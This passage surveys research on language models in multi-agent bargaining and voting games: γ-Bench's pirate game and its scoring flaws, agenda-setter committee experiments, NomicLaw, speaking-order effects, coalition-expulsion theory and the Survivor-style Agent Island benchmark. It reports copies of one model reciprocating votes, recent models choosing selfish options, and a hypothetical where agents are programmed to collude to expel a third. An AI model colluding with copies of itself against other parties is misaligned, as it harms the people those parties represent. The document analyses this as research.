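The first player now has to offer 22 at the start. If the second player accepts, the first player keeps 78. Otherwise the first player gets 45 points in the second stage, worth 27 in the first. The average is

$$0.75 \times 78 + 0.25 \times 27 = 65.25.$$

A first player who makes the equilibrium offer of 16 gets only 27, because the second player always refuses and makes the counteroffer. Offering 40 guarantees the first player 60, which is worse than the result of offering 22 but far better than that of offering 16. Offering 40 becomes the best choice once the chance of refusal exceeds about 32%. In a single ultimatum game with the same kind of responder, the chance of refusal would have to exceed 40%.

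Generosity has a similar effect. Suppose nobody refuses a profitable offer, but the second player knows that the first would split the points equally in the last stage. The first player's 50 points there are worth 30 in the second stage, so the second player can offer 30 and keep 70. That raises the opening offer from 16 to $0.4 \times 70 = 28$. The first player loses 12 points because of a generous offer that it never has to make. If instead the second player is generous and would offer 80 in the second stage, it would keep 20, and the first player could open with an offer of only 8.

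A proposer who needs two other votes, like A in the five-agent game, runs the risk that either voter refuses. In Osaka, 86% of people accepted GPT-5.4's offers below 50, nearly all of which were 40. If two voters each accept with that probability, independently, the plan passes 74% of the time. Paying a third voter raises this to 95%. But copies of one model may not answer independently, and if they all refuse the same offer, paying a third voter doesn't help.

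## How language models play the pirate game

The main published test of language models on the pirate game is part of γ-Bench, a set of eight games for groups of agents. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen models on γ-Bench. A 2024 version of the paper was titled *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*. All thirteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current systems play.

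### Ten copies of one model

Ten copies of a model play pirates 1 to 10, who divide 100 coins. Each copy receives the rules and its rank. Pirate 1 proposes the first plan, and every pirate votes to accept or reject it. After a rejection, the survivors see the failed plan and how many pirates accepted it, but not which ones. Each model plays five games.

In the prompt, the pirates' first goal is to survive and their second is to collect coins. A pirate "may also prefer to throw another pirate overboard" if this doesn't harm its other goals. The word "may" leaves open how an indifferent pirate votes. Pirate 1 should keep 96 coins if indifferent pirates vote against the plan and all 100 if they vote for it. The prompt also requires a majority to accept the plan, but the scoring lets a tie pass. A model that takes "majority" to mean more than half will look for six votes instead of five.

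Half of the score depends on the plans. For each one, Huang and colleagues add up how many coins each pirate's share differs from the equilibrium plan. The other half is the proportion of correct votes, leaving out the proposer's own. A voter should accept two or more coins and refuse zero. It should accept a single coin only if its rank and the proposer's are both odd or both even, because the next proposer would leave those pirates out. With $G$ coins, an average distance of $d$ and a proportion $v$ of correct votes, the score is

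$$50\left(1-\frac{d}{2G}\right)+50v.$$

### A game between copies of GPT-3.5

Huang and colleagues print one full game, played by GPT-3.5.

| Proposer | Plan | Equilibrium plan | Distance | Yes votes | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 96, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| Pirate 2 | 99, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 96, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 6 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
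| Pirate 3 | 50, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 44 | 97, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 94 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 7 |

Pirate 1 kept four coins too many and left out four payments of one coin, so its plan was 8 coins from the equilibrium. The plan failed and pirate 1 went overboard. Pirate 2 kept three coins too many and left out three payments, so its plan was 6 coins from the equilibrium. Pirate 2 also went overboard, one vote short, although pirates 5 and 10 supported its plan, which gave them nothing.

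Pirate 3 kept 47 fewer coins than the equilibrium plan gives it. It offered 44 of them to pirate 10 and one each to pirates 4, 6 and 8, who all get nothing under that plan. The differences across all the pirates add up to a distance of 94 from the plan, but everybody accepted the proposal.

The average distance is 36, which earns 41 of the 50 points for plans. The voters were right 19 times out of 24, which earns another 39.6 points. The total is 80.6, the highest of GPT-3.5's five games. Nearly all the points lost on plans came from the only plan that passed.

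### Thirteen models

The table shows ten of the thirteen averages, with the standard deviation over the five games. The other three, for two older versions of GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mixtral model, were between 67 and 70.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 86.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 6.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 84.3 | 8.8 |
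| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | 71.6 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 65.6 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 64.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57.4 | 14.3 |

Five games are too few to rank the top five models, whose averages lie within four points of one another. The smallest LLaMA model scored higher than the two larger ones, but that could also be luck, because the 70B model's scores ranged from 42.8 to 81.8 over its five games.

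### Other wordings, prompts and amounts of gold

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the prompt four times and checked the new versions by hand. In slides for the paper, they describe the pirate game as one of the two games most sensitive to wording, which they attribute to its complicated rules. But scores also vary a good deal when the wording stays the same.

| Model | Range over five games, same prompt | Range over five wordings |
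|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.5–80.6 | 53.7–87.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 42.8–81.8 | 42.8–88.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.6–94.0 | 77.8–92.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3–93.7 | 67.9–93.7 |

Scores varied somewhat more across the wordings, but with five games on each side, even GPT-3.5's difference could be chance. Rewriting can also accidentally change the rules. In one version of another game, where players guess two-thirds of the average number, GPT-4 replaced "average" with "median" in one of the rules, and nobody caught the change when checking by hand.

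Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step raised its average over all eight games from 45.9 to 57.9. Its published pirate score fell from 80.6 to 71.2, but the 71.2 is doubtful. Huang and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, and each of the four resulting pirate scores matches, to the decimal, a different repeat of the unchanged game (the first, second, fourth or fifth). This looks like a copying error, so the effect of step-by-step prompting on the pirate game is unknown.

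Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, may have mattered more for GPT-4o, which scored 99.5 at temperature zero and 77.3 at the default of one. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. Each score seems to come from a single game, so this is only weak evidence that temperature matters. Still, at least one 2024 model could play very close to the equilibrium, since a score of 99.5 requires every vote to be correct and the plans to be only about two coins from the equilibrium on average.

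The researchers also changed the number of coins. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 79.2 with 4 coins, 85.3 with 5, 92.2 with 100 and 98.6 with 400. The formula penalizes greed less as the number of coins grows, so the higher scores may not reflect better play. A first proposer who keeps everything is always 8 coins from the equilibrium plan. This proposer gets none of the 50 points for plans when there are 4 coins, and 49.5 when there are 400.

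A further problem with 4 coins is that pirate 1 has five equally good plans. Pirate 2 would also keep nothing if it had to propose, so pirate 1 can buy its vote for one coin, just like the votes of pirates 3, 5, 7 and 9. Pirate 1 needs only four of these five votes. If only the usual plan is scored as correct, an answer that gives any of the other four loses 12.5 points.

GPT-4o's results for different amounts of gold don't support any conclusions. They are almost identical to GPT-3.5's, and their default score doesn't match the one the paper reports for GPT-4o elsewhere.

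### What a high score rewards

If every pirate proposes to keep all the coins and refuses any plan that gives it nothing, the first eight pirates go overboard one after another. Pirate 9 then keeps 100 coins, because only two pirates remain and its own vote is half the total. All the votes are correct, and the plans are on average only 4.4 coins from the equilibrium. This crew scores 98.9, far above every average in the table, even though eight of its ten members fail at what the prompt calls their primary goal.

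Suppose that pirate 1 offers everyone ten coins and everyone accepts. Nobody dies, but the plan is 172 coins from the equilibrium. The score is 57, about the same as Gemini 1.0 Pro's average.

Huang and colleagues say in their slides that they measure the best strategy for a self-interested player, so it is reasonable that an equal split scores badly. But the greedy crew's score is wrong by the same standard. Near the equilibrium, a coin or two can decide whether the proposer lives, and the distance doesn't reflect this. If pirate 1 keeps 97 coins and pays three of the right pirates, its plan falls one vote short. If it keeps 95 and gives away one more coin than it needs to, its plan passes, even though both plans are two coins from the equilibrium.

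A proposer can also lose points for playing well against the voters it faces. Suppose every voter refuses anything below ten coins, and everybody knows this. The threshold is plausible, since Llama 3.3 70B, a later relative of the LLaMA models here, gave 10% as its minimum on average in the ultimatum game. At every stage, votes that would have cost one coin now cost ten. Pirate 1's best plan is to keep 60 coins and give ten each to pirates 3, 5, 7 and 9. That plan passes but earns only 32 of the 50 points for plans. The equilibrium plan earns all 50, even though these voters would reject it and throw pirate 1 overboard.

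The voting rule has the same weakness, because it assumes that all later proposers will play the equilibrium. In the third round of GPT-3.5's game, pirates 4, 6 and 8 accepted one coin each, and the scoring counts all three votes as mistakes. If pirate 3's plan had failed, the equilibrium was for pirate 4 to keep 97 coins and give one each to pirates 6, 8 and 10. Pirates 6 and 8 would have got their coin anyway and also seen pirate 3 drown.

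But they had just watched two proposers offer almost nothing to anybody. If pirate 6 saw any real chance that pirate 4 would do the same, and little chance of a generous offer, it was right to take the coin. Pirate 4 had an even better reason to accept, because the last two proposers had died and a pirate who puts survival first shouldn't take a risky turn at proposing for any number of coins.

As in the five-pirate game, a proposer must offer more coins to win a vote when the next proposer may be generous. If the voters expect pirate 2 to split the coins equally, they should refuse two coins from pirate 1, but the scoring would count every refusal as an error.

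The published rule that a voter should accept any offer of two or more coins is wrong for pirate 2, even if everyone plays the equilibrium. Pirate 2 will keep 96 coins if pirate 1's plan fails, so it should refuse an offer of ten.

### Failing to solve the game and adapting to the players

None of this shows that the models were adapting. Pirate 3 in GPT-3.5's game needed three votes besides its own and had information that two plans had failed. Paying one coin each to six pirates, instead of only three, used three more coins and protected the plan against unexpected no votes. The 44 coins for pirate 10 are harder to justify, because they bought a vote that the plan didn't need. The model had to write eight numbers that added up to 100, in order of rank, so pirate 10's share may be what was left over.

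Pirate 1's plan to keep everything could reflect greed, or it could be the correct solution if pirates vote yes when indifferent, which the prompt doesn't rule out. The prompt asks only for a formatted answer, and the printed game contains no reasoning that would show which explanation is right.

Huang and colleagues tested adaptation directly in the guessing game, where players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. When they told GPT-4o that the others would always choose 0, it chose 0 too. When they told it that the others would choose at random, it should have answered about 33, but its choices looked random. GPT-4o could therefore follow the equilibrium and still miss an easy best response to players who didn't, so it is risky to attribute a low score in the pirate game to clever adaptation.

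A better test would have two parts. In one call, the model would solve the game for equilibrium voters. In another, it would learn how the actual voters decide and make a proposal, which the researchers would score by survival and coins kept. Against voters who refuse fewer than ten coins, pirate 1 can keep at most 60. A proposer who offers the equilibrium split is thrown overboard with nothing, while one who splits the coins equally survives with a sixth of that maximum. A model that passes the first part but fails the second can solve the game but doesn't adapt. The benchmark's code, CUHK-ARISE's *GAMA-Bench* (2023), already supports mixed crews, human players and players who repeat fixed answers, but voters who refuse offers below a minimum would need a small addition.

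### Changes that would expose a memorised answer

Huang and colleagues take the equilibrium plan from Stewart's column, so it may have been in the models' training data. GPT-3.5 evidently didn't reproduce it in the printed game, since no proposer offered anything like it. For the models that scored well, we can't tell from the published averages whether they recalled the plan or calculated it.

Changing the number of coins hardly helps. A model that remembers "one coin to every other pirate, and keep the rest" gives a right answer for 4, 5, 100 and 400 coins. These changes would be harder to get past:

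| Change | What pirate 1 should do | What happens if it recites the 96-coin plan |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent voters accept | Keep all 100 coins | The plan passes, but it wastes four coins |
| A tie defeats the plan | Win five other votes instead of four | It gets at most five votes and goes overboard |
| Pirates 2 and 3 swap turns, as do 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9 | Pay pirates 2, 4, 6 and 8 | All four pirates it pays refuse |

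The new order has to change which pirates get paid. If pirate 1 still goes first and the other nine reverse their turns, the correct plan still pays pirates 3, 5, 7 and 9, so a memorised answer would pass.

Changing a rule works best when the story is also disguised. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) called the two moves in a prisoner's dilemma "GREEN" and "BROWN" to make models less likely to recognise the game. A model may still recognise the disguised game, but if a rule has changed, the answer it remembers will be wrong.

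### Newer models

CUHK-ARISE last added a model to its leaderboard, GPT-4o, in November 2024. No pirate-game scores seem to have been published since then, so there appear to be none for current models. *M3-BENCH* (2026) tests GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and other newer models on the ultimatum game and on games that involve voting. These games are related to the pirate game but don't require the same chain of reasoning.

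The old scores probably don't apply to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pirate game rewards planning many steps ahead, and reasoning models have been much better at that. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), language models played newly invented games against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary models won 7% to 9% of the time, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 won 36% and 33%.

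Models may also have become more willing to exploit others. In γ-Bench's dinner game, ten diners split the bill equally, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-4o ordered the cheap one about 89% of the time, but *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently choose the selfish option in dilemmas played once. The γ-Bench game lasted twenty rounds, which may partly explain the difference.

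Better reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will propose the equilibrium plan, though. GPT-5.4's opening offers were far from the equilibrium in Osaka's three-stage bargaining game, and the ten-player pirate game has many more stages to work back through.

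## Committees of language models with one agenda setter

In the pirate game, the right to propose passes down the line as proposers go overboard. In a committee with a single agenda setter, one participant keeps it. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a preprint dated November 2026, tests whether language models can use that advantage. Its author is Fuad Ali. (The earlier results on setters with several proposals, by Ali and colleagues, come from the economist S. Nageeb Ali.)

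Three representatives each speak for one constituency and are prompted to get the best payoff for it. One of them, the agenda setter, makes the only final offer. All three then cast binding votes, and if the offer fails, every constituency receives its fallback. Each request, offer and vote comes from a separate call to the same model.

### An offer that could not pass

In one game, an offer needed all three votes and the setter could choose among four plans.

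| Points for | P1, the request | P2, the offer | P3, the fallback | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | 51 | 77 | 41 | 57 |
| Requesting party | 58 | 33 | 42 | 47 |
| Third party | 60 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| **Groups that gain** | **3** | **2** | **0** | **3** |

The second representative publicly asked for P1. The setter offered P2, which would have given the second constituency nine points less than the fallback. The second representative voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone received the fallback.

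P1 and P4 would both have left all three constituencies better off, and P4 would have given the setter six points more than P1. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, assumed a setter that knows what the voters want and picks the plan it likes best among those that enough voters will approve. That plan is P4 under unanimity, but it would be P2 if two votes were enough, because the third party also gains from P2. The model proposed P2 even though the game required unanimity.

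P2 could still have been a sensible gamble if the second representative was likely to approve a loss by mistake. If it votes yes with probability $p$, P2 gives the setter $77p + 41(1-p)$ points on average, which is more than the 57 points from P4 only if $p$ is above 44%. In the experiment's 60 games, no representative in that position voted yes.

### Majority rule and unanimity

In an earlier study, Fuad Ali had GPT-4.1 play 18 games, each with eight plans, under majority rule and under unanimity. Interests conflicted in 12 of the games, and exactly one plan in each of those would have benefited everyone. The setter made an opening offer, the other two representatives made counteroffers simultaneously, and the setter then made its final offer. Each game had two versions of this last stage, one in which the setter saw only which plans the others had named and one in which it also saw their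 messages. The 12 conflict games therefore produced 24 final offers under each rule.

| Conflict games | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Offers that passed at one group's expense | 15 | 0 |
| Offers that passed and benefited everyone | 0 | 2 |
| Offers that failed | 9 | 22 |

The 15 deals under majority rule fit the theory, in which an agenda setter wins just enough votes and leaves the remaining group worse off. The failures don't fit it, because every menu included a plan that benefited everyone, and a setter who could predict the votes would have passed something all 24 times under either rule.

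Unanimity protected the weakest group mostly by keeping things as they were. Across all 18 games, the group that did worst received 5.1 points more than under majority rule, on a scale from 0 to 100. A three-vote requirement would have blocked all 15 harmful deals even if every offer and vote had stayed the same. But unanimity rarely led to a better deal. The setters put the compromise to a final vote only twice, and the other representatives never proposed it in their 24 counteroffers. Seeing the others' messages had no clear effect on how much setters conceded.

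In all six games without a conflict, the plan that was best for everyone passed. GPT-4.1 could evidently read the payoffs and follow the procedure. It had trouble when its favourite plan would not pass.

In a three-person experiment with human players, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018, *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*) found longer delays under unanimity than under majority rule. Those players could keep bargaining after a failed vote, whereas GPT-4.1's games ended after one. Some of the 22 failures might have become late agreements if the setter could have made another offer after a veto.

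### Showing the setter how many groups gain

The setters may not have been checking who would vote for their plans. To test this, Fuad Ali returned to the recorded games and asked GPT-4.1 for new final offers, which were not put to a vote. Some prompts included an aid with a count of the groups gaining from each plan, a reminder of how many votes the plan needed, and an instruction to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the setter proposed the compromise once with the standard instructions and nine times with the aid.

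The final experiment added binding votes and used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba. Qwen first had to pass a screening test of 24 simple decisions, such as finding the plan that paid its own group the most. It got 23 right. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters got 22 and didn't qualify.

Qwen played 60 games with four plans each, like the one in the worked case. In each game, two copies of the setter received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain from each plan. The last column below shows the average result for a setter that picks plans at random.

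| Offers in 60 games | Without counts | With counts | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter's favourite, which harms the requesting party | 54 | 29 | 15 |
| The requested compromise | 4 | 17 | 15 |
| The compromise that pays the setter more | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| The fallback | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **Offers that benefit everyone** | **6** | **31** | **30** |

The voters approved every offer that benefited everyone, so the counts raised the number of such agreements from 6 to 31. This increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

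The improvement brought the setters only to the level of random choice. Under the theory, the right offer was the compromise that gave the setter more points. Setters with the counts made that offer 14 times, while random choice would make it 15 times on average. If every game had the payoffs of the worked case, the setter's constituency would average 42.2 points without the counts, 47.6 with them, and 47.5 under random choice. Always granting the request would yield 51 points, and always offering P4 would yield 57.

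Setters may have used the counts as a simple cue, because they could succeed by picking any plan marked "3" without predicting anybody's vote. The nearly even split between the two compromises fits this explanation, since both were marked "3". A setter that used the counts to find its best passable plan would have chosen the compromise that gave it more.

An earlier set of 60 games showed a larger increase, from 1 agreement to 37. But in those games, only the setter who saw the counts received the reminder about three votes, so either the counts or the reminder could have caused the increase.

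### People waste agenda power differently

Human agenda setters also get less than the theory predicts. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) reports experiments in which people with sole control of the agenda could bargain with the voters but couldn't impose their favourite plan. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, students who proposed first often offered equal splits when they couldn't work out who was in a weak position.

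Those students offered more than the theory required, while Qwen's setters usually offered too little. Under unanimity, a setter loses less by offering too much than by offering too little. In the worked case, it loses six points by offering P1 instead of P4, and 16 by offering P2.

### What the votes leave out

In all 83 failed offers in the final experiment, the representative who voted no had already asked for a plan that would have benefited everyone. Someone who saw only the votes would conclude that this representative had blocked a deal the other two wanted, as they would about the second representative in the worked case. If the group could also vote to remove obstructive members, anyone relying on the record of vetoes would suspect the wrong member.

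On every menu, however, the requesting party's best plan was one of the two compromises, so a purely selfish party would have made the same request, and the requests are not evidence of public spirit. In GPT-4.1's games, the setter overlooked the compromise, and so did the other parties, none of whom asked for it.

The voters' accuracy may also depend on the design, because each voter saw its own payoff under the offer next to its fallback and only had to compare the two numbers. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five parties took turns proposing packages that settled five issues, and a package needed four votes to pass. Each party had private scores for the options and a minimum total score it should accept.

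| Model | Games with an agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini agreed to almost everything, including many packages that a party should have refused. With reasoning, it reached fewer agreements, but the share of games that ended in a sound one rose from 32% to 82%. An agenda setter facing the less careful voters could pass plans that the theory rules out, so an offer like P2 might be a good gamble.

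Sarker and colleagues built on an earlier game by Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which a single proposer selects the final deal and software checks it against each party's minimum. Because software does the checking, the game can test the proposer's judgement but can't show whether voters would approve deals that fall below their own minimum.

The evidence that the counts changed Qwen's offers is fairly strong, because each game compared two setters in the same position. The evidence about language models in general is much weaker. One author ran the studies, each with a single model in all three roles, and neither GPT-4.1 nor this version of Qwen is a reasoning model. The payoffs were public and the menu was short. Earlier results also guided the design of later experiments, with no statistical correction across the series.

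A current reasoning model might easily find P4 in a table of four plans, but newer models can also fail to use what they have worked out. In the Osaka bargaining experiment, GPT-5.4 refused offers that were worth more than its own counteroffers would bring. Neither setter got to make a sequence of binding proposals, the condition under which Ali and colleagues predict the greatest agenda power.

### When every agent proposes

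In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied committees without an agenda setter. Their agents write rules for legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, justifies it, and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The agents can see all earlier proposals, votes and scores.

The experiments used ten open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama and Gemma. Mixed groups had one agent from each model and played 120 rounds in total. Uniform groups had five copies of one model.

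An agent earns 10 points if its proposal wins and nothing if another agent's does. If the vote is undecided or tied, every agent earns 5. If all ten agents vote for themselves, they tie, and the group earns 50 points for the round, compared with 10 when somebody wins. Universal self-voting is an equilibrium because an agent that switched its vote to another proposal would make that proposal win and earn nothing itself.

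The mixed groups were far from this equilibrium. Gemma 3 voted for itself in 3% of rounds and Llama 3 in 44%, with most of the other models between 15% and 33%. Self-voting was more common in some uniform groups, at 87% for Llama 2, 74% for Qwen3 and 55% for Gemma 2. The agents that supported others' rules may have judged those rules on merit, or may not have noticed what the scoring rewarded.

Hota and Jokinen attribute the differences between mixed and uniform groups to the variety of models. But the mixed groups were also twice as large, which affects most of the measures. The next table adds the approximate rates that random voting would produce.

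| Measure | Ten different models | Random, ten agents | Five copies | Random, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent returns the vote of a previous supporter | 16% | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| Agent keeps the same vote from one round to the next | 28% | 10% | 57% | 20% |
| The first mover's rule wins | 12% | 10% | 25% | 20% |

Votes were more stable in the uniform groups, but in both kinds of group they were nearly three times as stable as random votes would be. The first mover's apparent advantage is also close to what group size alone would produce. However, copies of one model reciprocated votes more than twice as often as random voters would, compared with 1.6 times as often for agents in mixed groups.

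One of the published measures reflects only group size. Hota and Jokinen report that agents used 11% of all possible voting links in mixed groups and 25% in uniform ones, and they interpret the higher figure as denser support among copies. But $n$ agents with one vote each can use only $n$ of the $n(n-1)$ possible links, which is one-ninth (11%) for ten agents and one-quarter (25%) for five, whoever they vote for.

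Agents moved into or out of the winning bloc in 39% of transitions between consecutive rounds in mixed groups and 36% in uniform ones. Coalitions were therefore fluid in both, but it is unclear how much of this was due to strategy, because an agent could also change sides when the new proposals were better. Hota and Jokinen also didn't check whether competing proposals differed in substance, so copies of the same model that supported one another may have been voting for almost the same rule.

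DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 mixed rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Thirty rounds ended undecided. These differences are too large to be chance. They reflect how much the proposals and arguments appealed to this particular set of voters. They can't come from agenda power, because every agent could put a rule on the ballot.

### Speaking first

An agent can also influence a group by speaking first. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this in *When Order Matters* with groups that answered multiple-choice questions, so there was no payoff to divide. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, reading everything said so far, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The experiment used 798 questions and ten model pairings.

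Influence was measured on questions where the two models had disagreed when answering alone. When the group chose one of those two answers, it chose the stronger model's 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last. Alone, the stronger models averaged 62.3% and the weaker ones 41.3%.

Speaking first may not explain the whole difference. A stronger model that speaks last has already read two answers from copies of the same model, and it may defer to them because they agree. Having the stronger model speak second would have helped separate the two effects, but the experiment did not test that order.

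When the stronger model spoke last, a prompt that made it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. The weaker models sometimes had something useful to add, and making them more agreeable as well increased the stronger model's influence further but lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.1% to 67.2%.

Other studies suggest that the effect of speaking order depends on the task. *When Order Matters* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which viewpoints placed later had more influence. That experiment rearranged finished answers within a prompt, whereas changing the speaking order also changes what later agents write.

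*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. All three agents' attitudes started further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents schedule meetings, the first speaker often shaped the discussion by suggesting times or ruling them out. Speaking order affected agents' privacy but made almost no difference to their excess costs, which were 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the others.

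If early answers carry too much weight, agents can write their own answers before reading anyone else's. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) found that writing answers independently improved the decisions of groups built on Llama 3. Kaesberg also cites evidence that models' votes depend on the order of the options. An agent that writes the ballot could therefore influence the vote by choosing the order, even if it had to include every option.

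The first speaker in a debate lacks agenda power in the formal sense, because it can influence the others only by changing their minds and can't stop them from giving a different answer. An agenda setter doesn't have to persuade anyone. In the worked case, even if the other two representatives had preferred P1 and said so, they would still have gained by approving P4 if the setter had offered it. Hiding the discussion from the agents would remove the first speaker's influence but not the setter's power.

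The same distinction helps explain a result from human bargaining. Tremewan and Vanberg kept the basic payoffs and voting rules of the Baron-Ferejohn game but let players make proposals and vote whenever they liked. Most games still ended with a minimum winning coalition, but the proposer's usual advantage was reversed. Making an early offer no longer helped much because other players could still make better ones.

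## Votes that remove a participant

In the pirate game, the crew remove a proposer because its plan failed, and the order of proposers shows who is at risk next. A group can also vote directly on whether to remove someone. Anyone can then be the target in any round, and the others may gain from removing a participant who has done nothing wrong.

Suppose five agents, A to E, share 100 units equally and a majority can expel anyone. A, B and C can raise their shares from 20 units to about 33 by expelling D and E. But A and B would then be a majority of the three who remain, and could expel C and take 50 each. Before voting to expel D and E, C needs to work out whether A and B will expel it next.

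### Coalitions that hold together without promises

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled votes that remove participants in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, a member proposes a group that should stay. If members with enough voting power approve, everyone outside that group loses their vote and their share of the prize. Those who remain can hold further votes of the same kind until they agree to keep everyone who is left. Each member wants above all to be in the final group, and then to get as large a share as possible. Members can promise to stop after one expulsion, but the promise is not binding.

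A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group within it both has enough votes to expel the rest and is itself self-enforcing. A coalition of one is self-enforcing because it contains no smaller group, so we can start there and check larger coalitions in order of size.

Suppose a majority of voting power can expel members, and everyone has almost the same power, with small differences that break ties. In a group of two, the slightly stronger member can expel the other. In a group of three, any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel its partner. The weaker one foresees this and votes against the expulsion, so the three stay together.

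A group of four is unstable because three members can expel the fourth and then be safe from one another. Groups of five and six are also unstable because three members can still win the vote. A group of seven is stable. If it began to break up, it would shrink to three members or one, the only smaller stable sizes. At most three members would survive, and their votes aren't enough to start the process.

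| Group size | Fewest members who can win a vote | Largest smaller group that is stable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Stable |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Shrinks to 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Stable |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Shrinks to 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Shrinks to 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Shrinks to 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | Stable |

Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, so the next are 15 and 31. In the five-agent example, A, B and C can safely expel D and E, because no two of the three can trust each other enough to expel the third.

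In this model, being strong can get a member expelled. When several coalitions could win, the members settle on the one with the least total power, because each of them gets a larger share of that power. In a group of four, the three weakest members therefore expel the strongest.

The argument for seven assumes that members know who would be expelled next. Suppose four members expel the other three, and a random draw then decides which of the four has to leave. Each of the four has a three-in-four chance of getting a third of the prize, which is worth a quarter of the prize on average, more than the seventh each started with. Members who care only about their average payoff would take this gamble unless expulsion did them harm worth more than three-sevenths of the prize, on top of losing their share. A software agent that only stops earning when expelled might therefore take a gamble that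 a pirate who fears drowning would refuse.

The stable sizes also depend on the voting rule. If members have exactly equal power and a tie defeats an expulsion, neither member of a pair can expel the other. Any two members of a group of three can then safely expel the third, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8. If an expulsion takes at least two-thirds of the votes, the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 7. Requiring more votes for an expulsion can therefore make a member less safe, because it protects the others from each other after that member is gone.

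Commitments have a similar effect. If an operator programmed A and B never to vote against each other, they could expel C and keep 50 units each.

### Agent Island

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) tested language models in a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven different models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, the players take turns choosing someone for a private conversation, and each then tells the group why it should stay. Everyone votes in secret for a player to remove and writes down a reason. The player with the most votes is removed, and a random draw breaks ties. All seven players, including those already removed, then update their notes on the game. After the fifth round, the last two players make a final pitch, and the five removed players choose the winner.

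Unlike in the theoretical model, a player must be removed every round, so three players can't protect themselves by agreeing to stop the removals. Removed players also keep some influence because they form the jury, so a player who betrays a partner may later need that partner's vote.

The data cover 999 games and 49 models. Murphy ranks the models with a Bayesian version of the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns each one a skill, λ. A model's chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

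$$P(i\text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Every model starts with an expected skill of 1, and the method revises these values to fit the results. A win against strong opponents raises a model's estimate more than a win against weak ones.

GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97). Against six opponents with a skill of 1, it would win 48% of the time. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. A random player would win one in seven. GPT-5.2 came next with 3.10, then GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86, but their scores are too close to rank the two with confidence. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, came 42nd with 0.26.

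The score counts only wins, so a model that loses every final scores no higher than one that is always voted out first. It also doesn't distinguish a model's ability to avoid removal from its ability to persuade the jury. Murphy cautions that the models received no explicit reward for winning, so they might play differently when more is at stake.

### Pacts in one printed game

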